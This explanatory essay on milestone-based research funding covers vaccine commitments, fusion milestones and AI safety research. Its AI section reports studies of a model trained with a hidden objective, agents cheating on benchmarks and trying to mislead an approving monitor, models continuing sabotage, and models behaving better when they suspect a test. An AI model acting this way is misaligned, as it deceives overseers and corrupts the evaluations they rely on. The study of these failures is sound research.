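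The commitment addressed a problem that economists call hold-up. Once a company has paid for a factory, buyers can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none. Promising the money first protects the investment. However, if the donors had only added a subsidy to each dose, a sole supplier could have collected the whole fund slowly from a small factory. Tying the money to promised capacity was meant to prevent that. A later paper, *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022), showed that the best terms depend heavily on how close the product is to completion.

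Supply to the 73 countries grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine has saved 700,000 lives, but some of those children would have received it without the commitment, and the researchers write that "we lack a valid counterfactual".

The best available comparison is with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, introduced at about the same time without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found much faster uptake than for other vaccines, but cautioned against crediting the commitment alone, because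 other programs had been promoting the vaccine and the World Health Organization had already recommended it.

The donors also wanted to speed up the development of new vaccines, but the record there is poor. The final independent evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new products. Only one new vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified during the program, and it arrived in 2020, five years later than expected. GSK and Pfizer invested about $500 million in capacity between them, but they had planned at least part of that before the commitment began. Both did develop four-dose vials, which cut the cost per dose.

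Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, was harsher. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and argues that donors set the price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make. The two companies expanded capacity only enough to meet their contracts, which tends to happen when contracts specify a number of doses. Demand turned out to be higher, and by MSF's account shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

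Kremer and colleagues reply that a price above manufacturing cost can make sense, because donors lose far more if a company refuses to take part than if they overpay a little. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal. That result depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings. The Serum Institute later agreed to supply its vaccine at $2 a dose (Gavi (2020)), though by then the market was established and the company had received other development funding.

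Paying for results therefore worked best here at getting companies to make more of something they already knew how to make. Regulators were going to test the vaccine anyway, and anyone could count the doses. Poor countries also had to pay part of the price, which would have exposed a vaccine that met the specification but nobody wanted. NASA provided a similar check on its cargo companies because it was their customer, but the fusion program has no such buyer.

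### An invented company and a tempting shortcut

A small model with invented numbers combines these ideas. Its costs and payments could be in millions of dollars. A company can do the real work for a milestone, which costs 12 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Or it can take a shortcut, which costs 3 and achieves nothing of value but may still get past the reviewers. The shortcut could be fraud, or it could be a test under unusually easy conditions that technically meets the criteria. The payment for an approved milestone is 10, and reviewers always approve real success.

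Suppose real success is also worth 12 to the company because it brings a product closer. Real work then earns 0.8 × (10 + 12) − 12 = 5.6 on average. The shortcut earns 10 times its chance of passing, minus 3. It beats real work only if it passes more than 86 percent of the time, so even a careless review is enough to make real work the better choice.

A company that gains only the payment loses 4 on average by doing real work. It will take the shortcut if that has more than a 30 percent chance of passing, and otherwise it will do nothing. Many research groups with no product to sell, including most in AI safety, are closer to this case.

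| Payment | Private value of success | Average profit from real work | Shortcut wins if it passes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 5.6 | 86% of the time |
| 10 | None | −4 | 30% |
| 16 | None | 0.8 | 24% |
| 4 | 12 | 0.8 | 95% |
| 10 | 12, but from approval alone | 5.6 | 39% |

Raising the payment to 16 makes real work barely profitable even if the work has no private value to the company. But it also makes the shortcut more attractive, so reviewers must now catch at least three-quarters of shortcuts. A much higher payment would help, because real work is more likely to earn it than a shortcut that reviewers usually catch. At 30, the company would do the real work as long as reviewers caught at least half of shortcuts, but the funder would be offering two and a half times what the work costs.

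When the work has private value to the company, a smaller payment works better. A payment of 4 is enough to make the real work worthwhile, and the company then gains more from the shortcut only if the shortcut passes more than 95 percent of the time. This supports the fusion program's requirement that companies pay more than half the cost themselves, since a company with little private value would be unlikely to accept those terms.

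The last row describes a risk to the funder. The fusion companies say the department's approval helps them raise money. If investors respond to the approval rather than the achievement, a company that passes by using a shortcut gets their money too, so reviewers have to be much stricter. Private value protects the funder only when it comes from something a shortcut cannot produce, such as a machine that works or a customer who tests it.

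Strict review also has a drawback, because reviewers who reject more shortcuts will probably reject some honest successes. If the payment is 16 and there is no private value, real work stops being profitable when reviewers wrongly reject more than one success in sixteen. If the payment is 10 and the private value is 12, the company would still do the real work even if reviewers wrongly rejected half of its successes.

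The model leaves out reputation and later milestones, both of which make shortcuts less attractive. It also assumes that the company knows which approach is the real work, but in exploratory research perhaps nobody knows that at the start.

### Conditions for paying by milestone

Milestone payment should work when the following are true, though there is a serious objection to each.

1. The milestone covers most of what the funder wants, and the work it leaves out either gets easier as the company pursues the milestone or belongs to someone else. But a funder that can describe the result this well may be buying production more than discovery, as the vaccine donors were.
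2. Reviewers can reliably tell a real success from a shortcut. In a new field, the people with enough knowledge to do this are few, and many of them will work for the company, its rivals or its investors.
3. The recipient gains from real success, apart from the payment and the approval. The trouble is that a recipient with enough to gain would do the work anyway. In the model, a company that values success at more than 15 needs no payment at all.
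4. The recipient can pay for the work in advance and survive a failure. This favors companies that already have investors, while the Energy Department's small grants did the most for companies that had none.
5. The funder has committed to later stages, and a failed attempt doesn't end the project if there is another promising route. A funder that forgives failure, however, gives up part of the reason for paying by result, and it may be unable to tell an honest failure from a lack of effort.

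## Which fusion milestones are disputed, and what can a review panel settle?

Reviewers can tell a real success from a shortcut more reliably for some kinds of milestone than for others. The table runs from the milestones they can check most directly to those that depend on judgment. The last row is an exception, because a license is easy to check but shows little about the physics.

| Kind of milestone | Examples | What reviewers can confirm | What they cannot confirm |
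|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware test | Commonwealth's magnet, Zap's 1,080 shots | Current, field, number of shots | Whether the part will survive years in a plant |
| Fusion output | Q above 1 (no company has announced it) | Neutrons released, heating energy delivered | Whether a plant would be affordable |
| Plasma conditions | A target temperature or Lawson parameter | Temperature and density, and confinement time with some inference | What gain a larger machine would reach |
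| Simulation | Realta's plasma model, Focused Energy's fuel target | That the model reproduces past experiments | Whether a new machine will behave the same way |
| Plant design or roadmap | ARC, Athena, Helios | That the parts fit together on paper | Output, cost and opening date |
| License or workforce | Commonwealth's license application | That the company did the paperwork or the training | Anything about the plasma |

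The Department of Energy required a design and roadmap from every company, and these are near the bottom of the table. Its optional milestones for Q and plasma conditions are near the top.

### Measurements that need interpretation

Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases one neutron, so counting neutrons is the most direct way to measure fusion energy. In August 2026 Fuse, a California company outside the Milestone program, announced 1.27 trillion neutrons from a single shot. According to *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026), this was a record for a commercial fusion company. The shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy, compared with 8.6 million joules from Livermore's April 2025 shot.

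A neutron count is also weak evidence of progress toward a power plant. Daniel Jassby, a retired physicist from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is one of the field's harshest critics. His *Twelve Axioms of Fusion Energy R&D* describes a generator made by the company Phoenix that ran for over 100 hours and produced about 30 times as many neutrons every second as Fuse's whole shot. Phoenix sells neutrons for uses such as making isotopes and has no plans for a power plant. Jassby also warns that some neutrons come from stray nuclei hitting the vessel wall. Reviewers would have to exclude those neutrons.

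Plasma conditions need more interpretation, because physicists often have to infer how long a plasma holds its heat. Wurzel and Hsu used published figures for stored heat and heating power to calculate a confinement time of 12 thousandths of a second for Tokamak Energy's ST40 machine. This gave the same triple product that the company had reported. For Zap's FuZE machine, they used published values for temperature and density but had to assume a confinement time of one millionth of a second. This value rests on the assumption that heat escapes mainly with the plasma flowing out of the end of the column, which they wrote "would benefit from further study". If the heat escapes twice as fast, the triple product is half as large. A temperature milestone is therefore less open to dispute than a confinement milestone.

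Simulations have the worst reputation. Jassby says they explain all past results and wrongly predict almost all future ones. His best example is laser fusion, where models from the early 1970s on kept predicting ignition at whatever energy the next laser would deliver, first 1,000 joules, then 10,000, then 50,000. He also accused modelers of adjusting their codes to show that the National Ignition Facility would need only 1.8 million joules for ignition, because that was the most it could supply.

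He wrote that before the facility passed Q = 1 in 2022 with 2.05 million joules. The models he mocked were nearly right about the energy, but reaching Q = 1 took 13 years of experiments after the laser opened. A milestone for a simulation is worth more if the company also has to test the model against a new experiment.

### What 14 experts can learn from a plant design

The 14 experts who reviewed Commonwealth Fusion Systems' ARC plant judged whether its major systems could work together. The company says they also examined the technologies and steps that lead from SPARC to ARC.

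A review panel can find contradictions in a design, such as a blanket too thin to protect the magnets or a wall that would receive more heat than its material can take. It can also notice when a roadmap omits a necessary experiment. But a preconceptual design contains little detail, so approval means only that the experts found no fatal flaw at that level.

ARC may supply more or less than 400 megawatts. According to an Ars Technica report quoted on Slashdot, Commonwealth expects about 1,130 megawatts of fusion power, in the middle of a range from 900 to 1,300. The plant would turn the expected amount into 500 megawatts of electricity and use 100 of those itself. At the same efficiency, the range implies a net output of roughly 300 to 475 megawatts. Even the low end is six times the 50 megawatts the program requires, so the panel had little reason to worry about it, though it would matter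 a great deal to a utility that had planned on 400.

Commonwealth and some outside physicists also disagree about how much to claim for ARC before SPARC runs. In June 2026 the company said that its five peer-reviewed papers "validate" ARC's physics, according to Bloomberg's *Gates-Backed Firm Says Its Fusion Tech Validated to Make Power* (2026). Four days later, Gibney's *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (2026) reported that some researchers thought only results from an operating reactor could validate the predictions. Commonwealth itself says it will use SPARC's results to fine-tune ARC, so both sides expect SPARC to test the predictions.

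Outsiders have settled a fusion dispute before. In 1968 Soviet physicists announced results from their T-3 tokamak that were far better than anything in the West, and many Western physicists doubted them. The next year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the plasma's temperature and confirmed the claim. The ARC panel could not run a test like this because it had no plasma to measure.

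Jassby would expect little from any panel. Another of his axioms is that all review committees approve any fusion proposal, mainly because the members aren't spending their own money. The public record can't disprove this, since the department and the companies announce only approvals. He was writing about proposals, though, and a panel would find it harder to approve a milestone if a magnet had failed to hold its field. The department could answer him by publishing how many milestones its panels have rejected or sent back, without naming the companies.

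### What counts as net energy

Commonwealth calls a Q above 1 "net fusion energy". Only one machine, Livermore's, has achieved it. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on Commonwealth's blog, Shankland (2026) argues that SPARC will be next.

John Holdren, a Harvard physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, thinks this is the wrong threshold. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), which he updated in 2026, he says that true breakeven requires the fusion energy to make as much electricity as the whole system used. His figures for the two best-known machines, with Livermore's Q added, look like this:

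| | JET, 2023 | National Ignition Facility, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy released | 69 million joules | 8.6 million joules |
| Q | 0.33 | 4.13 |
| Electricity it could have made, as a share of electricity used | About 1/70 | About 1/80 |

Livermore's Q is more than ten times JET's, yet by Holdren's measure the two are about equally far from breakeven.

Commonwealth has a good answer to part of this. JET used hundreds of megawatts largely because its magnets were copper, which heats up when it carries current. ARC's superconducting magnets would avoid that loss. An experiment's electricity use therefore partly reflects equipment that a power plant would replace, while Q measures the plasma itself. But a Q just above 1 would still be far below the 20 or so that a practical magnetic plant needs, and the phrase "net energy" can easily mislead people who don't know that.

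Jassby goes further than Holdren. In a January 2026 essay for the newsletter of the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics and Society, he wrote that no fusion device had ever produced one watt of electricity from fusion reactions. He expected a few watts in the 2030s from "a gimmick or stunt", a few kilowatts in the 2040s, and no net electricity in the foreseeable future.

Less than six months later, Realta, one of the eight companies in the Milestone program, announced that its machine had generated electricity and lit a row of light bulbs. *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported* (Lobner, 2026) compares this result to early milestones in nuclear fission. Realta's device collects charged particles that leak out of the end of the magnetic mirror and turns their motion directly into current. The company reported several amps at about 100 volts.

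Those numbers show that the electricity almost certainly didn't come from fusion. One amp is about six billion billion charges per second. If fusion reactions had supplied them, the machine would have been releasing more than a megawatt of fusion power for every amp, vastly more than the private record that Fuse announced in August. The particles must have been ordinary plasma, carrying energy from Realta's heating systems. The test does show that the converter works, which could matter for the efficiency of a future plant, but it doesn't refute Jassby's claim.

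A funder can avoid this dispute fairly easily by stating in the milestone which energy goes in the numerator, which goes in the denominator, and over what period. The period is easy to forget. Holdren divides average powers and gets 33 percent for JET's 2023 record, while Wurzel and Hsu list 37 percent for the same shot. The difference wouldn't matter to either argument, but a company whose payment required 35 percent would be paid under one figure and not the other.

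### Helion's unpublished results

Helion, which is outside the Milestone program, is the best example of what happens when no independent reviewer can check a company's results. It fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with a magnetic field, and plans to recover electricity directly as the plasma expands and pushes back on the field. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* describes the design and the arguments about it.

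Direct recovery changes which milestones are relevant. Helion says its models show that it can turn more than 85 percent of the plasma's energy into useful electricity. If that included all the energy used for heating, and nothing else in the plant drew power, Helion would break even on electricity at a Q of about 0.18, while a plant with a steam turbine would need at least 1.5. So Helion could in principle make net electricity without reaching the Q above 1 that the department encourages.

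John Slough, a Helion co-founder who has since split with the company, says that firing the plasma rings together so fast causes instabilities that would destroy the plasma's magnetic confinement before enough fusion could happen. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replies that Slough relies on "dated" one-dimensional models and that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow.

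The other point concerns the fuel Helion eventually wants to burn, a mix of deuterium and helium-3, which produces fewer high-energy neutrons but needs a hotter plasma. In Kirtley (2023), the company's physics case for this fuel, the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons. This helps because the nuclei do the fusing while hot electrons radiate energy away. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues replied in February 2026 that collisions pass heat from the nuclei to the electrons, which makes the requirements "much more demanding". Helion answered that the nuclei have to stay hotter only for the length of a pulse.

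A later paper, *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), calculates that this kind of machine would have to confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field is below 25 tesla. Helion's reaction takes less than one millisecond. The calculation assumes that the nuclei have the usual spread of speeds for their temperature, and Helion says its compressed plasma doesn't.

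Measurements during a pulse would do much to answer these questions. Helion has announced that Polaris, its latest machine, reached 150 million degrees Celsius and fused deuterium with tritium, but it publishes very little about the plasma's core performance. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American, "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take."

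The company's record gives outsiders a reason to want the data. In 2021 it said it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024, but that year passed without news of a breakthrough (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported that it was hedging on when it would sell electricity. Investors had still valued the company at $15.5 billion that June, according to Proctor (2026), in *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*. They may have seen results that the public hasn't.

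An independent panel could test the central claim without learning much about the design. Helion's Polaris machine stores up to 50 million joules in capacitors before each pulse, and the panel could measure how much electricity returns to them afterwards, first with a plasma that doesn't fuse and then with one that does. If the department reopened the program's $0 option, Helion could get such a check without accepting a subsidy or publishing its data. Otherwise, the clearest test will be whether Helion fulfills its contract to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts by 2029, which includes financial penalties for failing to deliver.

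### Are tritium and materials coming too late?

Most companies are building machines to prove their plasma physics and leaving tritium breeding for later. Jassby thinks breeding is impossible. He argues that in a magnetic device, less than 10 percent of the injected tritium fuses before it escapes, and the plant has to recover the rest from pumps, walls and pipes.

If a plant's blanket makes 1.1 tritium nuclei for every one that burns, and 5 percent of the fuel burns on each pass, 19 nuclei escape for each one burned. The blanket's surplus is only a tenth of a nucleus per nucleus burned, so the plant can lose about one in 190 of those that escape. If 30 percent burns, which Jassby allows may be possible in inertial devices, it can lose about one in 23. These targets are demanding, but they don't prove that recovery is impossible. Whether a plant can meet them depends on how much tritium the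 walls trap and how quickly the plant can extract it, and no fusion machine has run long enough on tritium to show that.

Commonwealth's answer is the breeding tests it plans to run in Britain, where it is the first international company to join the government's blanket program, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026). The company says the tests will show it can make enough fuel to keep ARC running. They can measure how much tritium a blanket produces, but Jassby's question also covers recovering unburned fuel, which can only be tested with a working plasma or a separate test of the fuel system.

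Carter's criticism is milder than Jassby's. He says the industry has yet to seriously address tritium breeding and some of its other burdens, and hopes the national laboratories will take them on. DOE has partly accepted that division of labor. The research awards it announced in January 2025 included blanket tests and fuel-cycle testing at Savannah River. In April 2026 it promised another $135 million for work on fusion's hardest technical barriers.

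Materials raise a similar timing problem. Holdren warns that neutrons could weaken a plant's structure so quickly that replacing parts would make the plant uneconomic. Companies can't fully test this in advance because the test requires years of exposure to intense neutrons, which only a fusion plant or a specialized source can supply.

Starting with the plasma makes sense because a company whose plasma fails will never need a tritium-breeding blanket. But nearly every company depends on tritium, so one bad result on tritium could affect almost the whole industry after it had spent billions of dollars. That is a reason to pay for fuel and materials tests early, even though investors may find them less exciting.

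### Who should see the metrics?

Most of the program's metrics are confidential and each company proposes its own milestones, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that met its milestones had set ambitious ones.

There are good reasons to keep milestones confidential. A list of metrics, dates and costs amounts to a company's business plan, and rivals could use it to learn which problems the company finds hardest. In many countries, a company can also lose the right to a patent if it publishes technical details before filing. Secrecy may also lead to harder milestones, because companies have more reason to propose easy ones if they would have to fail in public.

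Companies inside and outside the program have nevertheless published a good deal. Zap announced the full criteria for its three-hour test. Wurzel and Hsu's comparison of fusion machines includes peer-reviewed results from Zap, Tokamak Energy, TAE and the Canadian company General Fusion. In General Fusion's best compression experiment, the plasma's density rose almost 200-fold, but its temperature barely changed because heat leaked out faster than the compression could add it.

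Plasma results are easier to share than the details of a manufacturing process, so a single disclosure rule for all milestones would be a mistake. The department could publish the criteria for plasma milestones once a company has met them, and keep engineering metrics secret for a few years. The panel could still say publicly whether an engineering target was below, equal to or above the best previous result. That would tell outsiders most of what they need to know about the target's difficulty without revealing how the company met it.

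### Agreement on the physics, disagreement about the future

Jassby, Holdren and the companies all accept the same basic measures of progress. Wurzel and Hsu plot tokamaks, lasers and pinches on one chart, and Jassby judges machines by their Q, triple product and neutrons. When the experts disagree about a measurement, as with heat loss in Zap's plasma, they generally know which experiment would help settle it.

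They disagree much more about which results matter and how soon a plant will follow. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, while Carter thinks a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible. Both could be right, because a pilot plant doesn't have to make money.

Other critics doubt that fusion will be worth buying even if it works. Dering, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus* that using fusion for energy isn't feasible despite the companies' optimistic announcements, and that public research funding should stop focusing on power generation. Tang, Noll and colleagues argue in *Nuclear energy* that the leading designs are unlikely to become competitive because their expected experience rates are low. An experience rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. A review panel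 can examine a company's cost estimate for its first plant, but measuring an experience rate would require building several.

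## Can AI safety research be divided into milestones that an outsider can check?

Fusion companies and their critics argue about costs and dates, but they accept the same definitions of temperature, Q and the Lawson parameter. AI safety researchers have no shared measures of that kind. They want to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse by people or by pursuing goals their developers never intended. Work on the second problem is called alignment.

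Lawson's formula gives a plasma's gain from its density, temperature and confinement time, but no theory turns measurements of an AI system into the chance that it will do harm. The harm may come from a rare failure in a situation nobody has tested, or from a system nobody has built yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, note that research on misalignment often involves forecasting risks from future systems, which nobody can check when the research is done.

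Even a very large test can't rule out rare failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs to run about three million tasks without a failure, and those tasks have to resemble real use. A system that handled 100 million tasks a day could pass this test and still fail up to 100 times a day.

A funder therefore has to pay for measurable results that stand in for safety. Four kinds look checkable: a computer-verified proof, the discovery of a deliberately planted flaw, a fall in the rate of a known failure, and research that experts judge valuable. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, took part in all four main studies described here, so little of the evidence comes from outsiders.

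### Proofs about software

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzz testing can find crashes only on the inputs it tries, while a formal proof covers every possible input. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, and the proof shows step by step that the code satisfies it. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so a funder doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

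Writing these proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem.

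EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The proofs show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux.

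Few results are easier for a funder to verify, but the guarantee is narrow. A library that returned the wrong answer every time would satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Its authors work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts. But their point is correct, because a proof checker confirms that a property holds without checking whether it is the property anyone wanted. A funder that paid for each proof would get many proofs of weak specifications unless reviewers read the specifications too.

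Proofs of this kind establish very little about whether an AI model is safe. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its user" as a statement about those numbers. Programmers can specify how the ordinary software around the model should behave. For example, they could try to prove that a sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, only opens network connections on an approved list. Such a proof would be useful even if the model were untrustworthy, but it would not stop the model from giving its users bad advice over an approved connection.

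The speed of the change also makes proofs hard to price. A funder that set a payment in 2025 based on the seL4 experience would have been paying far too much by the end of 2026.

### Flaws that someone planted

An outsider can also judge a safety method when the right answer is known in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams that knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

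The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about a list of such errors, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others on the list that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

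Three of the four teams found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and examined the model's internal workings. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This design is attractive for milestones because the funder knows the answer. Eric Gan and colleagues have since applied a similar idea to research code in *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (2026), where an auditor has to detect and repair sabotage. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a post by frmsaul on the forum LessWrong, lists auditing games among safety tasks whose results anyone can score.

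Testing a team on a single model would make a poor milestone, because the team could pass by luck. A funder could instead prepare ten models and flip a coin for each to decide whether it gets a hidden objective. The team would judge whether each model has one, and the funder would pay if at least nine answers were right. A team that guesses has about a 1 percent chance of passing. But a team whose methods are right 80 percent of the time passes only 38 percent of the time, so the test would usually deny payment to a team with a useful method. With twenty models and a pass mark of fifteen, the guessing team's chance is still only 2 percent, and the better team's chance rises to 80 percent. The test needs clean models too, because otherwise a team that reported a hidden objective in every model would get a perfect score.

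The test measures an auditor's skill at finding planted objectives. A bad objective that a model acquired by accident might be harder to find. In the Anthropic study, the training data contained material about the errors the model learned to exploit, so a search of the data could reveal the answer. With an accidental objective, there might be no such documents. Teams paid to find planted objectives would also get better at recognizing how people plant them.

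### Reductions in a known failure

The third possibility is to pay for making a model fail less often. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how that might work. In the study, AI agents worked on ten failures in small, openly available models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

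For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It then tried again and could see what the other agents had tried. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

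The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 43 percent, although the ordinary average is 63 percent. A method that closes half the gap on all three scores higher, at 50 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

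Rising scores on those benchmarks would prove little, since the agents were working to raise them. The evidence that matters comes from three other tests:

- **A benchmark the agents never saw.** The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- **Larger models.** The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- **Simulated conversations.** Petri, an open-source auditing tool, puts a model through invented situations designed to bring out bad behavior. The trained models did better on almost every failure, at one, three and five turns of conversation.

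When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. A funder who tied a milestone to a single public benchmark would therefore probably pay for a better score and not much else.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

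Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, compared with the $150 an hour they paid researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. If reducing a known failure in a small model costs that little, a funder would waste money by offering a large reward for it. The expensive part is deciding which failures matter and building tests that are hard to fool, which Chen and colleagues leave to people.

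The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved its plans (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). Only one cheat reached the top three on a leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

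Resubmission is the easiest trick for a human team as well, and it doesn't feel like fraud. If a worthless method has a 5 percent chance of passing because of noise, a team that can submit it 14 times is more likely than not to pass at least once. A funder can prevent this by allowing only one final submission, or by having reviewers retrain the model and score it on new questions.

It is less certain how far the gains transfer to the most advanced models. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This raised the model's score on the simulated conversations to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent that the released Opus 4.8 scores after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, hundreds of times fewer than some published training programs use.

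But the researchers didn't test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through. They also couldn't test for failures nobody has described yet, because an agent needs a benchmark to work on. They acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in real use.

### Expert judgment

Much safety research doesn't produce a score. A researcher might propose a new way to think about deception, or argue that a popular method will fail on stronger models. A funder could ask a panel of experts whether such work is valuable, as the Energy Department does with plant designs, but that works as a milestone only if a different panel would probably give the same answer.

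Baig and colleagues measured how often safety researchers agree. They used Claude to write 135 research proposals answering 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores and said how confident they were. The study compared each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

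| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not generally improve agreement. Agreement rose well above chance only among the strongly confident judgments, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. To get a usable benchmark, the researchers kept only strongly confident judgments with scores at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

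So experts can agree about the clearest cases, but a funder would have to judge the rest too. If one proposal in every pair is better and researchers judge independently of one another, 53 percent agreement means that each researcher picks the better one about 62 percent of the time. The majority of a nine-person panel would be right nearly 80 percent of the time, and two such panels would still disagree about a third of the time. If the true agreement rate is 50 percent, which is consistent with the data, a larger panel wouldn't help.

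The study may underestimate experts. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the AI models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Judging a proposal also means predicting its results, and Howell found that officials' rankings of proposals in the Energy Department's small-grant program did not predict which companies would succeed. Experts might agree more about finished work, which the study didn't test.

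AI models cannot yet replace the panel. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were indistinguishable from chance. Models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, apparently because they gave too much weight to how well each answered it. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on pairs that answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. But the results give no sign that judgment about research improves automatically as models become more capable.

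Even perfect agreement would show only that safety researchers like the same proposals. It wouldn't show that the research they like makes AI safer.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a plasma, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can sometimes recognize a test from the text it is given.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested whether Anthropic's models try to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. It also examines whether the models could tell a test from real use. In later tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started any sabotage on its own, but Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as an older model to continue sabotage already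 under way. AISI wrote that it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model identified the situation as a possible test, even though it may not have behaved differently as a result.

A funder could also pay for a milestone without getting a safer model if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 2 percent when it thinks it is being tested. If it suspects half of all tests, the measured failure rate is 11 percent. If a new training method makes it better at spotting tests, so that it suspects 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 3.8 percent. A team paid for cutting failures by half would collect the money, even though the model would behave as badly in real use as before.

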